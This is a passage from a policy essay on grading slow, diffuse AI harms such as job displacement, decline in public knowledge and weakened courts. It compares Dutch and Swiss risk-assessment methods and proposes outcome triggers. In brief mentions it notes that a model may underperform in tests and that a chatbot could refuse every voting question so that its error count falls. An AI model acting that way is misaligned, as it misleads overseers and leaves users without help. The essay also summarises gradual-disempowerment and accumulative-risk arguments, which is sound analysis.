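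Under this rule, the jobs case gets an A in each of the eight years, as long as incomes and the deficit hold steady. It gets a B if the affected industries produce more than a tenth of GDP. If unemployment rose by the same eight points in one year, the same 400,000 additional people would be out of work at the end, but the rise would be graded "substantial", the top grade for that indicator.

Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid dropped the one-year rule from its 2022 guide. The guide covers a period of at least two years and puts the jobs case in class D after five years.

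The new rule may have the opposite weakness and miss harm that is later reversed. The network counts the net change in the national debt, so a rise of 3 points followed by a fall of 2.5 points belongs in class A. If experts treat unemployment the same way, 400,000 people could lose their jobs in one year and find new ones in the next without affecting the grade. Adding up the work lost in each year would avoid both problems.

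The limits may also have changed again in the ANV network's new assessment, *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid 2026* (2026), which the Dutch government sent to parliament in October 2026.

### How Dutch analysts graded a slow process

The 2012 guide had a separate procedure for slow harms, which it called process scenarios. Van der Horst and colleagues were concerned that analysts who write every scenario as an incident would neglect "insidious" developments. In simplified form, their procedure was:

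1. Describe the process and what drives it, including how the government might respond.
2. For each impact criterion, work out which circumstances would lead to each class.
3. Combine these circumstances into as many as three consistent versions: the mildest, the most severe and the most likely.
4. Grade each version from A to E, with the same criteria as for a sudden disaster.
5. Estimate how likely each version is in the next five years, in 10 to 15 years, and in 20 to 25 years.

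Their worked example is Lyme disease, which people catch from ticks. In the mildest version, the number of cases rises by 2,000 a year, and 5% of patients become chronically ill. There are at least three ways to count the chronically ill over five years:

| What the analyst counts | People | Class |
|---|---|---|
| How many more become chronically ill in the fifth year than at the start | 500 | C |
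| All the additional cases, added up over five years (100 + 200 + 300 + 400 + 500) | 1,500 | D |
| Everyone who is chronically ill | More than 10,000 | E |

Van der Horst and colleagues mention the first and last figures and choose class E. That shows how bad Lyme disease is, but the figure includes people who would have fallen ill even if the disease had spread no further. The second figure is a better model for grading AI's effects because it adds up harm over time but counts only harm above the baseline.

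The network did not grade slow threats in 2022, but the older procedure would suit AI quite well. Analysts could write mild, likely and severe versions of a 15-year decline in public knowledge, then grade all three. The grades might range from A to E, but that range would at least show readers how much the grades depend on the assumptions.

### Does slow harm need weaker safeguards?

Google cites the "lower velocity" of harm from manipulation, and society's ability to defend itself, as a reason not to recommend security measures that would substantially hold back innovation. This reasoning applies only to protecting models from theft and tampering, and Google recommends the same level of security for its manipulation threshold as for its weapons and cyberattack thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives speed more weight, because a harm must be instantaneous or irremediable to meet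 one of its criteria.

Neither company sets out a full argument for treating slow harm differently, but it would probably go like this:

1. People will notice a slow harm before it becomes severe.
2. Someone will then be able and willing to act.
3. They can undo the damage that has already occurred.
4. Therefore, developers can use weaker safeguards against slow harm than against sudden harm.

#### Will people notice?

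Premise 1 is mostly true of job displacement because payroll data record changes in employment, although economists may argue for years about whether AI caused a fall.

Damage to public knowledge is easier to miss because it shows up only if someone keeps asking the same survey questions. Institutional decline can take even longer to confirm. Confirming it would take until the fifth year in the institutions case, and it took a decade in Cambodia.

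#### Will anyone act?

People can notice a slow harm and still fail to stop it. Van der Horst and colleagues list two reasons: those responsible may have too little control over the causes, or the remedies may be so costly in the short term that they seem neither urgent nor feasible. Both could apply to job displacement. A government can pay for benefits and retraining, but if it restricts automation, its firms may lose business to foreign competitors.

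Erosion of public knowledge and institutions can be hard to reverse. The politicians who could act may owe their seats to misinformed voters, and the people with the power to repair the courts may be the ones who weakened them. Erosion also damages the elections, courts and free press that citizens normally use to stop a harmful policy.

Elsewhere in its framework, Google recommends stronger security for models that substantially accelerate AI research, partly because their theft could affect society's ability to adapt to and govern powerful AI. Large-scale manipulation could weaken the same ability.

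Even when a government acts, harm accumulates before the response takes effect. Suppose that in the jobs case the government needs one year to notice the problem and two to pass a law, and the law takes another year to stop the rise in unemployment. Workers lose 500,000 worker-years in those four years. If every step takes twice as long, they lose 1.8 million. Doubling the delay more than triples the loss because the number of people out of work grows throughout the delay.

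#### Can they undo the damage?

The Pennsylvania and German studies suggest that benefits and new jobs can restore a dismissed worker's income, but not always their health or happiness. A false belief about an election is easy to correct, but correcting it after the vote doesn't change the result. Institutions sometimes recover, as South Korea's did, but a new government can't give back the years someone spent in prison after an unfair trial.

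The Dutch criterion for nature shows how a severity scale can account for recovery. Serious pollution damage to 200 square kilometers of land is class A if it lasts less than a year, class C if it lasts between one and ten years, and class D if it lasts longer. A protected area has recovered only when its original ecosystem returns, not when a different one replaces it. By the same standard, a translator who ends up working in a warehouse has not fully recovered, even though unemployment is back to normal.

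An assessor could apply a similar rule to courts, so that a two-year loss of judicial independence would get a lower grade than a 20-year loss. The Dutch criterion for democracy does not ensure this.

#### How far the argument goes

The argument that slow harms leave time for correction is fairly good for job displacement, weaker for damage to public knowledge and weakest for damage to institutions. It also works better for services a company controls than for models that have been stolen. A company can change or withdraw a chatbot that turns out to mislead voters, but it can't take back a stolen model, however slowly the harm develops.

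Still, a slow harm gives people more chances to learn than a sudden one, and strict safeguards can deprive people of real benefits. It may be reasonable to release a model with weaker safeguards if someone is monitoring the harm and has committed in advance to act when it reaches a stated level. The safety case Google requires for manipulation could include such a commitment. A general expectation that society will adapt is a much weaker basis for release.

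### Could slow harm lead to an existential catastrophe?

If slow harm can lead to a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers, premise 3 fails completely. An existential catastrophe is one that kills everyone or permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. The philosopher Toby Ord uses "catastrophe" for a single decisive event and excludes "any combination of events that is bad in sum".

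*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risk, in which a superintelligent AI causes a sudden disaster, from accumulative risk. In accumulative risk, smaller harms, usually regarded as ethical or social problems, build up until they pass a critical threshold. Manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption might gradually make a society less resilient, until it collapses after a shock it could once have survived.

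Ord's definition seems to rule this out, but the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. The moment when recovery becomes impossible could be Ord's decisive moment, even if nobody recognizes it at the time.

The distinction affects which causes an assessor counts. Suppose AI weakens a country's courts, public trust and economy over 15 years, and a cyberattack then brings down the government. An assessor who records harm by incident would attribute the whole collapse to the attack and might conclude that better cybersecurity alone would have prevented it.

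Harms do not always reinforce one another, which is the weak point of the accumulative hypothesis. Mass unemployment could discredit a government that was undermining the courts and bring reformers to power. Countries have also recovered from wars and depressions, and nobody knows where a critical threshold for social collapse might lie. The hypothesis is a good reason to study how harms interact, but it does not justify putting every social harm in the top class.

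*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes one way in which slow changes could become permanent. The argument is roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part.
2. AI will become able to do more and more of this at lower cost.
3. Firms and governments that hold back will lose out to those that use AI, so most will keep replacing people.
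4. As institutions depend less on people, they will have less reason to serve them. People who lose economic power will also find it harder to defend their political power.
5. Humanity could therefore lose its influence permanently, even if no AI ever tries to seize power.

Premise 1 has some support from countries whose governments live on oil revenue instead of taxes, since many of these governments are not very accountable to their citizens. But Norway has a great deal of oil and has remained a democracy, probably because its institutions were already strong. Pensioners are another counterexample, since they keep considerable political influence after they stop working. A defender of the argument could reply that pensioners live in societies where other people still do most of the work, and that nobody has seen a democracy in which almost no one's work is needed.

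The step from premise 4 to the conclusion is the most doubtful. Voters could lose some influence without losing all of it, and they could tax AI companies or ban AI from certain roles while they still have the power. AI might also help citizens notice what they were losing and organize. Competition between countries would make such measures harder, but countries have sometimes agreed to limit dangerous technologies. The danger is plausible, but the argument doesn't establish how likely it is.

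### Discounting and the time horizon

The total harm depends on how many years assessors include and how much weight they give to later years. Suppose that in the jobs case 400,000 extra people remain out of work after the eighth year. The table shows the work lost over different periods, first with every year counted equally and then discounted by 3% a year from the second year.

| Years included | Worker-years lost, undiscounted | Worker-years lost, discounted at 3% |
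|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 5 | 750,000 | 694,000 |
| 8 | 1.8 million | 1.6 million |
| 20 | 6.6 million | 4.8 million |
| 50 | 18.6 million | 9.3 million |

Without discounting, the 50-year total is about 25 times the five-year total. Discounting only halves the 50-year total, so the choice of horizon matters much more here, especially for the Dutch method, whose cost criterion covers five years. On a scale where each class starts at ten times the level of the previous one, a 3% annual discount rate lowers a loss by a full class only if the loss is about 78 years away.

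It makes sense to discount future money because people can invest the money they have now, and future generations may be richer. These reasons do not apply to health or well-being, since a year of depression is as painful in 2050 as it is today. An assessor who is unsure whether a future harm will occur can lower its estimated likelihood without lowering its severity.

But counting every future year in full leads to a strange result if the horizon has no end, since any permanent harm, however small, would eventually outweigh any temporary one. If unemployment rose permanently by ten people, at a loss of half a WELLBY per person per year, the total loss would exceed that of the attack after 3,360 years.

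A better reason to stop counting eventually is that the baseline becomes less certain. Those ten jobs would almost certainly have disappeared within a century for some other reason, so AI's share of the loss shrinks with time. An assessor could report the total harm after five and 20 years, and whether it is still growing at each point. In the jobs case, this would show that the five-year figure leaves out almost nine-tenths of the 20-year loss.

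## Combining different harms in one assessment

Suppose a government can afford to respond properly to only one of the four hypothetical cases. It has to decide which is worst among the attack, the lost jobs, the decline in public knowledge and the weaker institutions, although each is measured in a different unit. Assessors can add up weighted grades, convert every harm into money, use only the worst grade, or present a severity profile, which lists the grades side by side without a total.

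### Adding up weighted grades

The 2012 Dutch guide, *Working with scenarios, risk assessment and capabilities*, adds up a scenario's grades on ten impact criteria:

Total impact = (w₁ × s₁) + (w₂ × s₂) + ... + (w₁₀ × s₁₀)

- s is the score on one criterion. Each class counts three times as much as the one below it, so A is 1, B is 3, C is 9, D is 27 and E is 81. A criterion that doesn't apply scores 0.
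- w is the weight of that criterion. Normally all ten weights are equal.

This rule assumes that enough mild harms add up to a severe one. Each class on the Dutch scale for deaths starts at ten times the level of the previous one but scores only three times as much, so the rule treats three disasters that kill 300 people each as equal to one that kills 3,000.

Dutch analysts check how much their results depend on such choices. They repeat the calculation with a linear scale, on which an E counts as much as five As, and with a factor of ten instead of three. The linear scale highlights scenarios that do damage on many criteria, while the factor of ten highlights those that are catastrophic on one. The analysts also try four other sets of weights. The designers originally wanted these weights to reflect the range of values in Dutch society, but a government research center could not confirm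 that they did.

Another check is to give equal weight to the five national interests instead of the ten criteria. The economy is the only criterion for its interest, so its share of the total doubles from a tenth to a fifth. Deaths are one of three criteria for physical safety, so their share falls from a tenth to a fifteenth if the three split that interest's weight equally. This reduction of a third results from how the designers grouped the criteria, without any judgment that lives matter less.

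### Converting harm into money

Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection (FOCP) puts a price on each kind of damage and adds up the results. FOCP's *National Risk Analysis Methodology* (2026) has 12 damage indicators, including these:

| Damage | Price in Swiss francs (CHF) |
|---|---|
| One death | 7.4 million |
| One life-threatening injury or illness | 500,000 |
| One minor injury or illness | 1,500 |
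| One person without an essential good or service for one day | 500 |
| One square kilometer of damaged ecosystem for one year | 330,000 |
| Loss of public confidence in government | 27 million to 87 billion, in eight classes |

FOCP intends the prices to show roughly what society would pay to avoid one unit of damage. For deaths, it relies on research into what people will pay to reduce the risk of accidents and illness. Of the CHF 7.4 million, CHF 2.4 million represents lost labor and consumer spending.

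The price for lost confidence is not based on such research. Experts choose one of eight classes, ranging from a few days of damaged confidence over an issue of medium importance to a lasting or even irreversible loss in which vigilante groups may form. FOCP then gives each class the average price of the same class of property damage, which is the only reason the top class of lost confidence is priced at CHF 87 billion.

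At these prices, the top class is equivalent to about 11,800 deaths, which may be reasonable. The lowest class, for which FOCP's example is highly critical reporting in the Swiss media, is equivalent to almost four deaths. Probably few Swiss people would accept that many deaths to avoid such reporting.

FOCP counts a kind of political damage that most AI frameworks leave out, and it states the value it assigns to that damage, so critics can substitute their own. But the method assumes that any harm can be converted into any other at a fixed rate. Reporting a profile of harms or the worst grade doesn't require that assumption.

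### Using the worst grade

The simplest rule gives a scenario the highest grade it receives on any criterion. The Dutch test for societal disruption works this way, since a class C for a single national interest is enough to meet it. The rule needs no weights, but it treats a C for democracy as equal to a C for deaths. It also leaves out harm on the remaining criteria, so a scenario with one E ranks the same as a scenario with ten.

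A severity scale may place different kinds of harm at the same level even when they are not equally severe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate AI risks on a scale with five severity levels and ten areas of harm. The "catastrophic" level starts at 1 million deaths and also includes authoritarian lock-in, which they concede might belong closer to 100 million deaths. They see no easy way to fix this without a separate study in which experts try to agree on the scale itself.

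### Leaving out the total

Readers of a severity profile weigh the different harms themselves. FOCP publishes a profile alongside its totals, using a diagram to show the class for each indicator, so that emergency planners can see which areas a disaster would hit hardest.

A profile can rank two scenarios only if one is at least as bad as the other on every criterion. Otherwise, somebody has to decide which criterion matters more. The method assumes that politicians will make this decision openly, but they could instead cite whichever grade supports what they already wanted to do.

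### The four cases compared

The table applies all four methods to the hypothetical cases. The columns from deaths to social impact show the severity profile, graded by the 2022 Dutch criteria. The weighted sum uses equal weights and the 2012 formula. A dagger (†) marks every value that depends on an assumption added to the case.

| Case | Deaths | Illness | Economy | Democracy | Social impact | Worst grade | Weighted sum | Swiss price |
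|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | B | – | – | – | B† | B† | 6† | CHF 444 million† |
| Jobs | – | E† | D† | – | – | E† | 108† | CHF 19 million† to CHF 30 billion† |
| Knowledge | – | – | – | B† | – | B† | 3† | None† |
| Institutions | – | – | – | C† | – | C† | 9† | None† to CHF 27 billion† |

The assumptions are:

- Attack: nobody is seriously injured, and the attack causes fear and temporary unrest in some groups. The price covers only the deaths.
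- Jobs: after five years, one in 20 of the 250,000 additional people out of work has a mild but chronic mental illness. Nobody dies early, and the national debt doesn't rise.
- Knowledge: experts treat the decline as limited damage to political representation, lasting more than six months.
- Institutions: the damage to the courts is considerable.
- All cases: a dash means that experts find no damage to grade. The Dutch limits apply without any adjustment for the size of the country.

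The jobs case comes first by a wide margin on both the weighted sum and the worst grade. Without the assumption about illness, its score drops to 27 and its worst grade to D, but it still comes first.

The Swiss prices are much less stable. The lower price for the jobs case is 12,500 minor illnesses at CHF 1,500 each, or about CHF 19 million. At that price, the jobs case is much less severe than the attack. This figure leaves out lost wages because FOCP measures the country's lost output by the fall in GDP, and automation may not reduce GDP. But FOCP also allows experts to count the lost output of the individuals affected. If each lost worker-year is worth CHF 40,000, the 750,000 worker-years lost in five years cost CHF 30 billion, which is 1,600 times the lower price.

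The price for the institutions case is CHF 27 billion if general confidence suffers significant damage for several months, but zero if the public doesn't lose confidence, however compliant the judges have become. None of the 12 indicators measures what people know, so the knowledge case has no price unless it also reduces people's confidence in the government.

#### Changing one weight

With equal weights, the institutions case scores 9 and the attack scores 6. If deaths count twice as much as each of the other criteria, the attack scores (2 × 3) + 3 = 9, and the two cases are tied. If deaths count three times as much, the attack scores 12 and ranks above the institutions case. The jobs case stays in first place unless deaths count more than 35 times as much as each of the other criteria.

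The order of the attack and the institutions case can also reverse without any change in weights:

- On the linear scale, where B is 2 and C is 3, the attack scores 4 and the institutions case 3.
- If experts consider the damage to the courts limited, the institutions case falls to class B and scores 3.
- If the attack also seriously injures 150 people, it gains a C for injuries and scores 15.

On the Dutch scale, an assessor can therefore say with some confidence that the jobs case is worse than the attack, but can't say the same of the institutions case. A weighted sum is probably best used to test whether a ranking holds under every reasonable set of weights. If it does, nobody needs to argue about the weights, and if it doesn't, politicians know which choice they have to make.

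The profile should be the main result, with any available burden estimates shown beside the grades. In the jobs case, for example, the assumed illness is mild, and a year of mild anxiety amounts to 0.03 DALY per person. A reader who sees only "E" for illness might instead imagine 12,500 people in intensive care.

### The Vlek and Cox critiques

The psychologist Charles Vlek (2013), in *How Solid Is the Dutch (and the British) National Risk Assessment?*, criticized the Dutch method for combining criteria rigidly and forcing very different scenarios into one comparison. He also found that it left out stakeholders and had unclear rules for which risks to accept and when to improve safety. He noted that these weaknesses were not unique to the Netherlands, and recommended outside review of the main parts of such assessments.

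The objection to forced comparisons is fair if a government publishes only a total. But a government already compares an attack with unemployment whenever it divides a budget between the police and retraining, so refusing to grade the two harms only makes the comparison less visible. Vlek's concern about decision rules is harder to answer, because a government can grade the institutions case as C and still not know what to do next.

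Vlek also objected to the "half-hearted" use of probability multiplied by effect as the definition of risk. The Dutch chose this approach deliberately because, according to the 2012 guide, a single number draws attention away from probability and effect, which people don't always weigh equally. FOCP also acknowledges that multiplication loses information. A one-in-1,000 chance of 60,000 deaths has the same product as the certain loss of 60 lives, but many people would consider it worse. The Dutch approach seems right, particularly for AI risks whose probability nobody can estimate well.

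Many organizations instead combine likelihood and severity in a risk matrix, a grid in which each cell has a rating. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Louis Anthony Cox (2008) showed mathematically that these grids can put risks in the wrong order. For example, suppose likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 is "high". A risk that is high on only one scale is rated medium, and a risk that is high on neither is rated low.

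| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Rating | Likelihood × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.70 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |
| Y | 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |

The grid ranks X above Y, although Y has four times the expected harm. The 2021 paper *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* calls this error "risk inversion" and repeats Cox's example about fuel leaks and an American military standard.

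The errors get worse if severe risks tend to be unlikely and mild ones likely. For both X and Y, likelihood and severity add up to 0.75. Among all risks with that total, every one rated medium has a lower expected harm than every one rated low. Using the grid to rank a medium risk against a low one from this group would therefore always give the wrong answer, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time. The blog Eight to Late (2009), which explains Cox's result, points out that this inverse relationship between likelihood and severity is quite common. AI risks may well follow it, since minor errors happen every day and no AI catastrophe has yet killed millions.

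A severity scale avoids this problem as long as nobody combines it with likelihood. But its classes also cover wide ranges. The Dutch class E for deaths starts at 10,000 and has no upper limit, so 12,000 deaths and 5 million get the same grade. Assessors should therefore publish the estimate behind each grade.

### Recent proposals for AI

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 sort AI risks by severity, but they offer little guidance on what to do about a slow harm at each level. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts risks by scope and by the philosopher Nick Bostrom's three levels of severity (imperceptible, endurable and crushing). An endurable harm is significant but doesn't completely ruin people's quality of life. Most of the harm in the three diffuse cases would probably count as endurable, so these levels are too broad to rank the cases.

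*Astra* (2026), a taxonomy of AI risks in India, has 37 classes of risk and links each to a concrete event and the harm it caused. Its discussion of scope and limitations lists three harms that it says cannot yet be verified in present deployments: the long-term erosion of human cognition, the loss of shared knowledge to synthetic media, and economy-wide job displacement. For these harms, requiring a concrete event has much the same effect as California's requirement of a single incident.

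Saeri and colleagues came closest to a threshold for societal harm. For each of 24 risks, their experts divided 100 percentage points among the five severity levels, covering the five years to 2030. Even assuming governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective measures, the experts gave an 11% chance to a catastrophe from inequality and unemployment, and the same chance to one from centralized power. Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe as intolerable and probably require action.

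These figures are too uncertain to trigger action by themselves. The researchers use 10% to compare risks, not as an objective threshold, and warn that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it. The experts rated only risks in their own fields and may have been unusually worried about them. The scale also sets a low financial threshold for catastrophe, at $100 billion in losses. The researchers raised it from $10 billion only after a pilot test, because some existing risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage a year.

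### From a grade to an action

Oil companies often attach an action to each color in a risk matrix. According to JPT, a journal for petroleum engineers, green means a risk is acceptable, yellow means the company should monitor it and if possible reduce it, and red means the company must do so. Most of the papers JPT discusses assigned the colors inconsistently, so some red risks were smaller than some yellow ones.

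A similar scheme for diffuse harm could have three steps. Monitoring means collecting the same figures at regular intervals. Investigating means finding out whether a change is real and how much of it AI has caused. Mitigating means responding, for example by paying for retraining, correcting a chatbot's answers or restricting how courts use software. The table shows possible triggers and when the hypothetical cases would reach them.

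| Step | Jobs | Knowledge | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Always | Always | Always |
| Investigate | 50,000 more people out of work than forecast (year 1) | Fall of 5 points (year 2) | Fall of 0.05 (year 2) |
| Mitigate | 100,000 more than forecast (year 2) | Fall of 10 points (year 4) | Fall of 0.10 (year 4) |

Most of these limits come from existing sources. The limits for jobs are the points where the Dutch table moves from class A to B and from B to C if the national debt is stable. The limits for institutions are the ones V-Dem's researchers use for a significant change and for an episode of decline. The limits for knowledge are assumptions, because no established scale exists. The margin of error for a change between two surveys of 2,000 adults is about three points, so a fall of five points is unlikely to be noise.

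Separate steps help when the data are noisy. In the institutions case, the decline becomes statistically significant only in the fifth year. A false alarm that leads to an investigation does little harm, so the trigger for investigating can be low. If the investigators find dismissed judges or ignored rulings in the second year, the government doesn't have to wait for the index to confirm the decline.

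Early mitigation can prevent most of the harm. In the jobs case, workers have lost 150,000 worker-years by the end of the second year, one-twelfth of the eight-year total. A response that took several more years to work would prevent much less.

#### Outcome triggers and capability thresholds

An outcome trigger takes effect after harm has begun. Capability thresholds suit catastrophes better, because the first harm may be thousands of deaths and developers can test what a model could do before they release it.

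Outcome triggers suit diffuse harm because tests before release reveal little about how employers will use a model, while the first 50,000 lost jobs are useful evidence about the next 350,000. Measuring outcomes also captures the combined effect of every developer's models. Capability thresholds apply to one model at a time and can miss harm from models well behind the frontier.

A serious weakness of outcome triggers is that the data may arrive too late. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026), a paper on replacing workers with AI, warns that institutions may already have suffered deep damage by the time displacement appears in tax receipts, demand for social services or political anger. The National Network of Safety and Security Analysts has a similar concern about latent threats, which often become very difficult to deal with after a tipping point that analysts may recognize only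 in retrospect.

Governments should choose indicators that change early. Hiring of young workers is a better indicator than tax receipts, and ignored court rulings are better than a yearly index. For harm that could become irreversible, it is safer to set the trigger too low than too high.

Imprecision alone is not a reasonable ground for rejecting outcome triggers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined whether developers state their risk tolerance as severity multiplied by probability. It gave OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 0% on this criterion because none of the framework's risks had a numerical probability. OpenAI can still use its capability thresholds, and governments could likewise use imprecise outcome triggers.

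#### Who should act

Saeri and colleagues asked their experts who was responsible for addressing each risk. For nearly all of the 24 risks, the experts considered developers of general-purpose AI "highly" or "primarily" responsible, and they gave governments, regulators and standards bodies similar ratings. They regarded users and the wider public as the most vulnerable but only minimally or moderately responsible. Saeri and colleagues add that when many parties share responsibility, there may be no one who takes it, so each trigger needs one named body that must respond to it.

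Developers should respond to what they can observe and change:

- Capability thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control
- The share of wrong answers to questions about voting, which a developer can reduce by correcting the model or directing users to an official source
- Signs that business customers no longer check a model's output, especially in courts and public agencies

Governments should respond to nationwide outcomes, such as unemployment and falling public knowledge, because a developer can't pay unemployment benefits or change labor law. Saeri and colleagues likewise assign problems of market structure and distribution to competition policy, labor protections and other public arrangements, because safeguards on a model can't solve them.

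The institutions case doesn't fit this division well, since a government that has weakened its courts is unlikely to investigate itself. An independent auditor or an international body could measure the index instead, and a law could require parliament to hold a public hearing when it falls by 0.05. This might work early in a decline, while parliament is still independent. Developers could also refuse to supply agencies that defy court rulings, but then private companies would be deciding which governments deserve their products.

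### Three objections

#### People will manipulate the indicators

Once an indicator triggers burdensome action, people have a reason to distort it. A government could move unemployed people onto training courses so they no longer count as unemployed. Schools could teach the answers to the survey's questions about elections. A developer could make its chatbot refuse all questions about voting, which would eliminate its wrong answers on the subject without leaving anyone better informed.

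Assessors can make indicators harder to manipulate by using several from different sources. For example, moving unemployed people into training courses would lower the unemployment rate but not raise the share of adults with a job. A survey can draw its questions at random from a large set, and an auditor can count a chatbot's refusals as well as its errors, since a chatbot can make fewer errors by refusing more questions. These methods don't prevent a government that controls the statistics office from manipulating the figures.

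Capability thresholds can be manipulated, as can triggers based on outcomes such as unemployment. A model may perform worse in a test than in real use, and a developer has a reason not to announce that a model has crossed a threshold. The risk of manipulation is therefore a stronger reason to audit both kinds of trigger than to prefer one. Outcomes do have the advantage that outsiders can measure them without a developer's permission.

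#### A wide score draws attention away from catastrophe

If a framework grades everything from pandemics to poor election knowledge, its users may spend less time on pandemics. A weighted sum could make this worse. Under the Dutch formula, a scenario that kills everyone in the country scores 81 for deaths, the same as three D grades on other criteria. It would probably score E on most of the other criteria too, but its total would still be only a few times that of a bad recession.

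The survey by Saeri and colleagues shows how averages hide this difference. Experts gave dangerous AI capabilities and false information nearly the same average severity, 3.49 and 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 5. But they gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 12.8% for false information.

This objection is a good one against a single score but much weaker against a severity profile. A developer can keep its capability thresholds for catastrophic risks, with their own staff and budget, while another team or a public agency monitors diffuse harm. Improvements in public knowledge should then be unable to offset a failed test for biological weapons. The two kinds of work may still compete for money, but they would do so even if nobody graded diffuse harm.

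#### Precise numbers hide value judgments

A total of CHF 27 billion depends on a price that officials chose, even though it looks like a measurement. Vlek warned that expert-led assessments may preempt judgments that belong to political authorities. For example, the choice between a linear scale and a factor of three determines whether the attack or the institutions case ranks as worse, yet hardly any voter would recognize it as a political question.

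However, words can obscure value judgments even more than numbers do. If a minister calls the attack "catastrophic" and the decline of the courts "regrettable", nobody can tell how many deaths the minister would accept to save the courts. With the Swiss figures, people can at least work this out and object.

The best response is to separate judgments from measurements. Experts would estimate how many people lost their jobs or how far the courts declined, and a legislature would vote on the boundaries between classes and on any weights. The assessors would then publish how the ranking changes under other weights, including those the losing side proposed.
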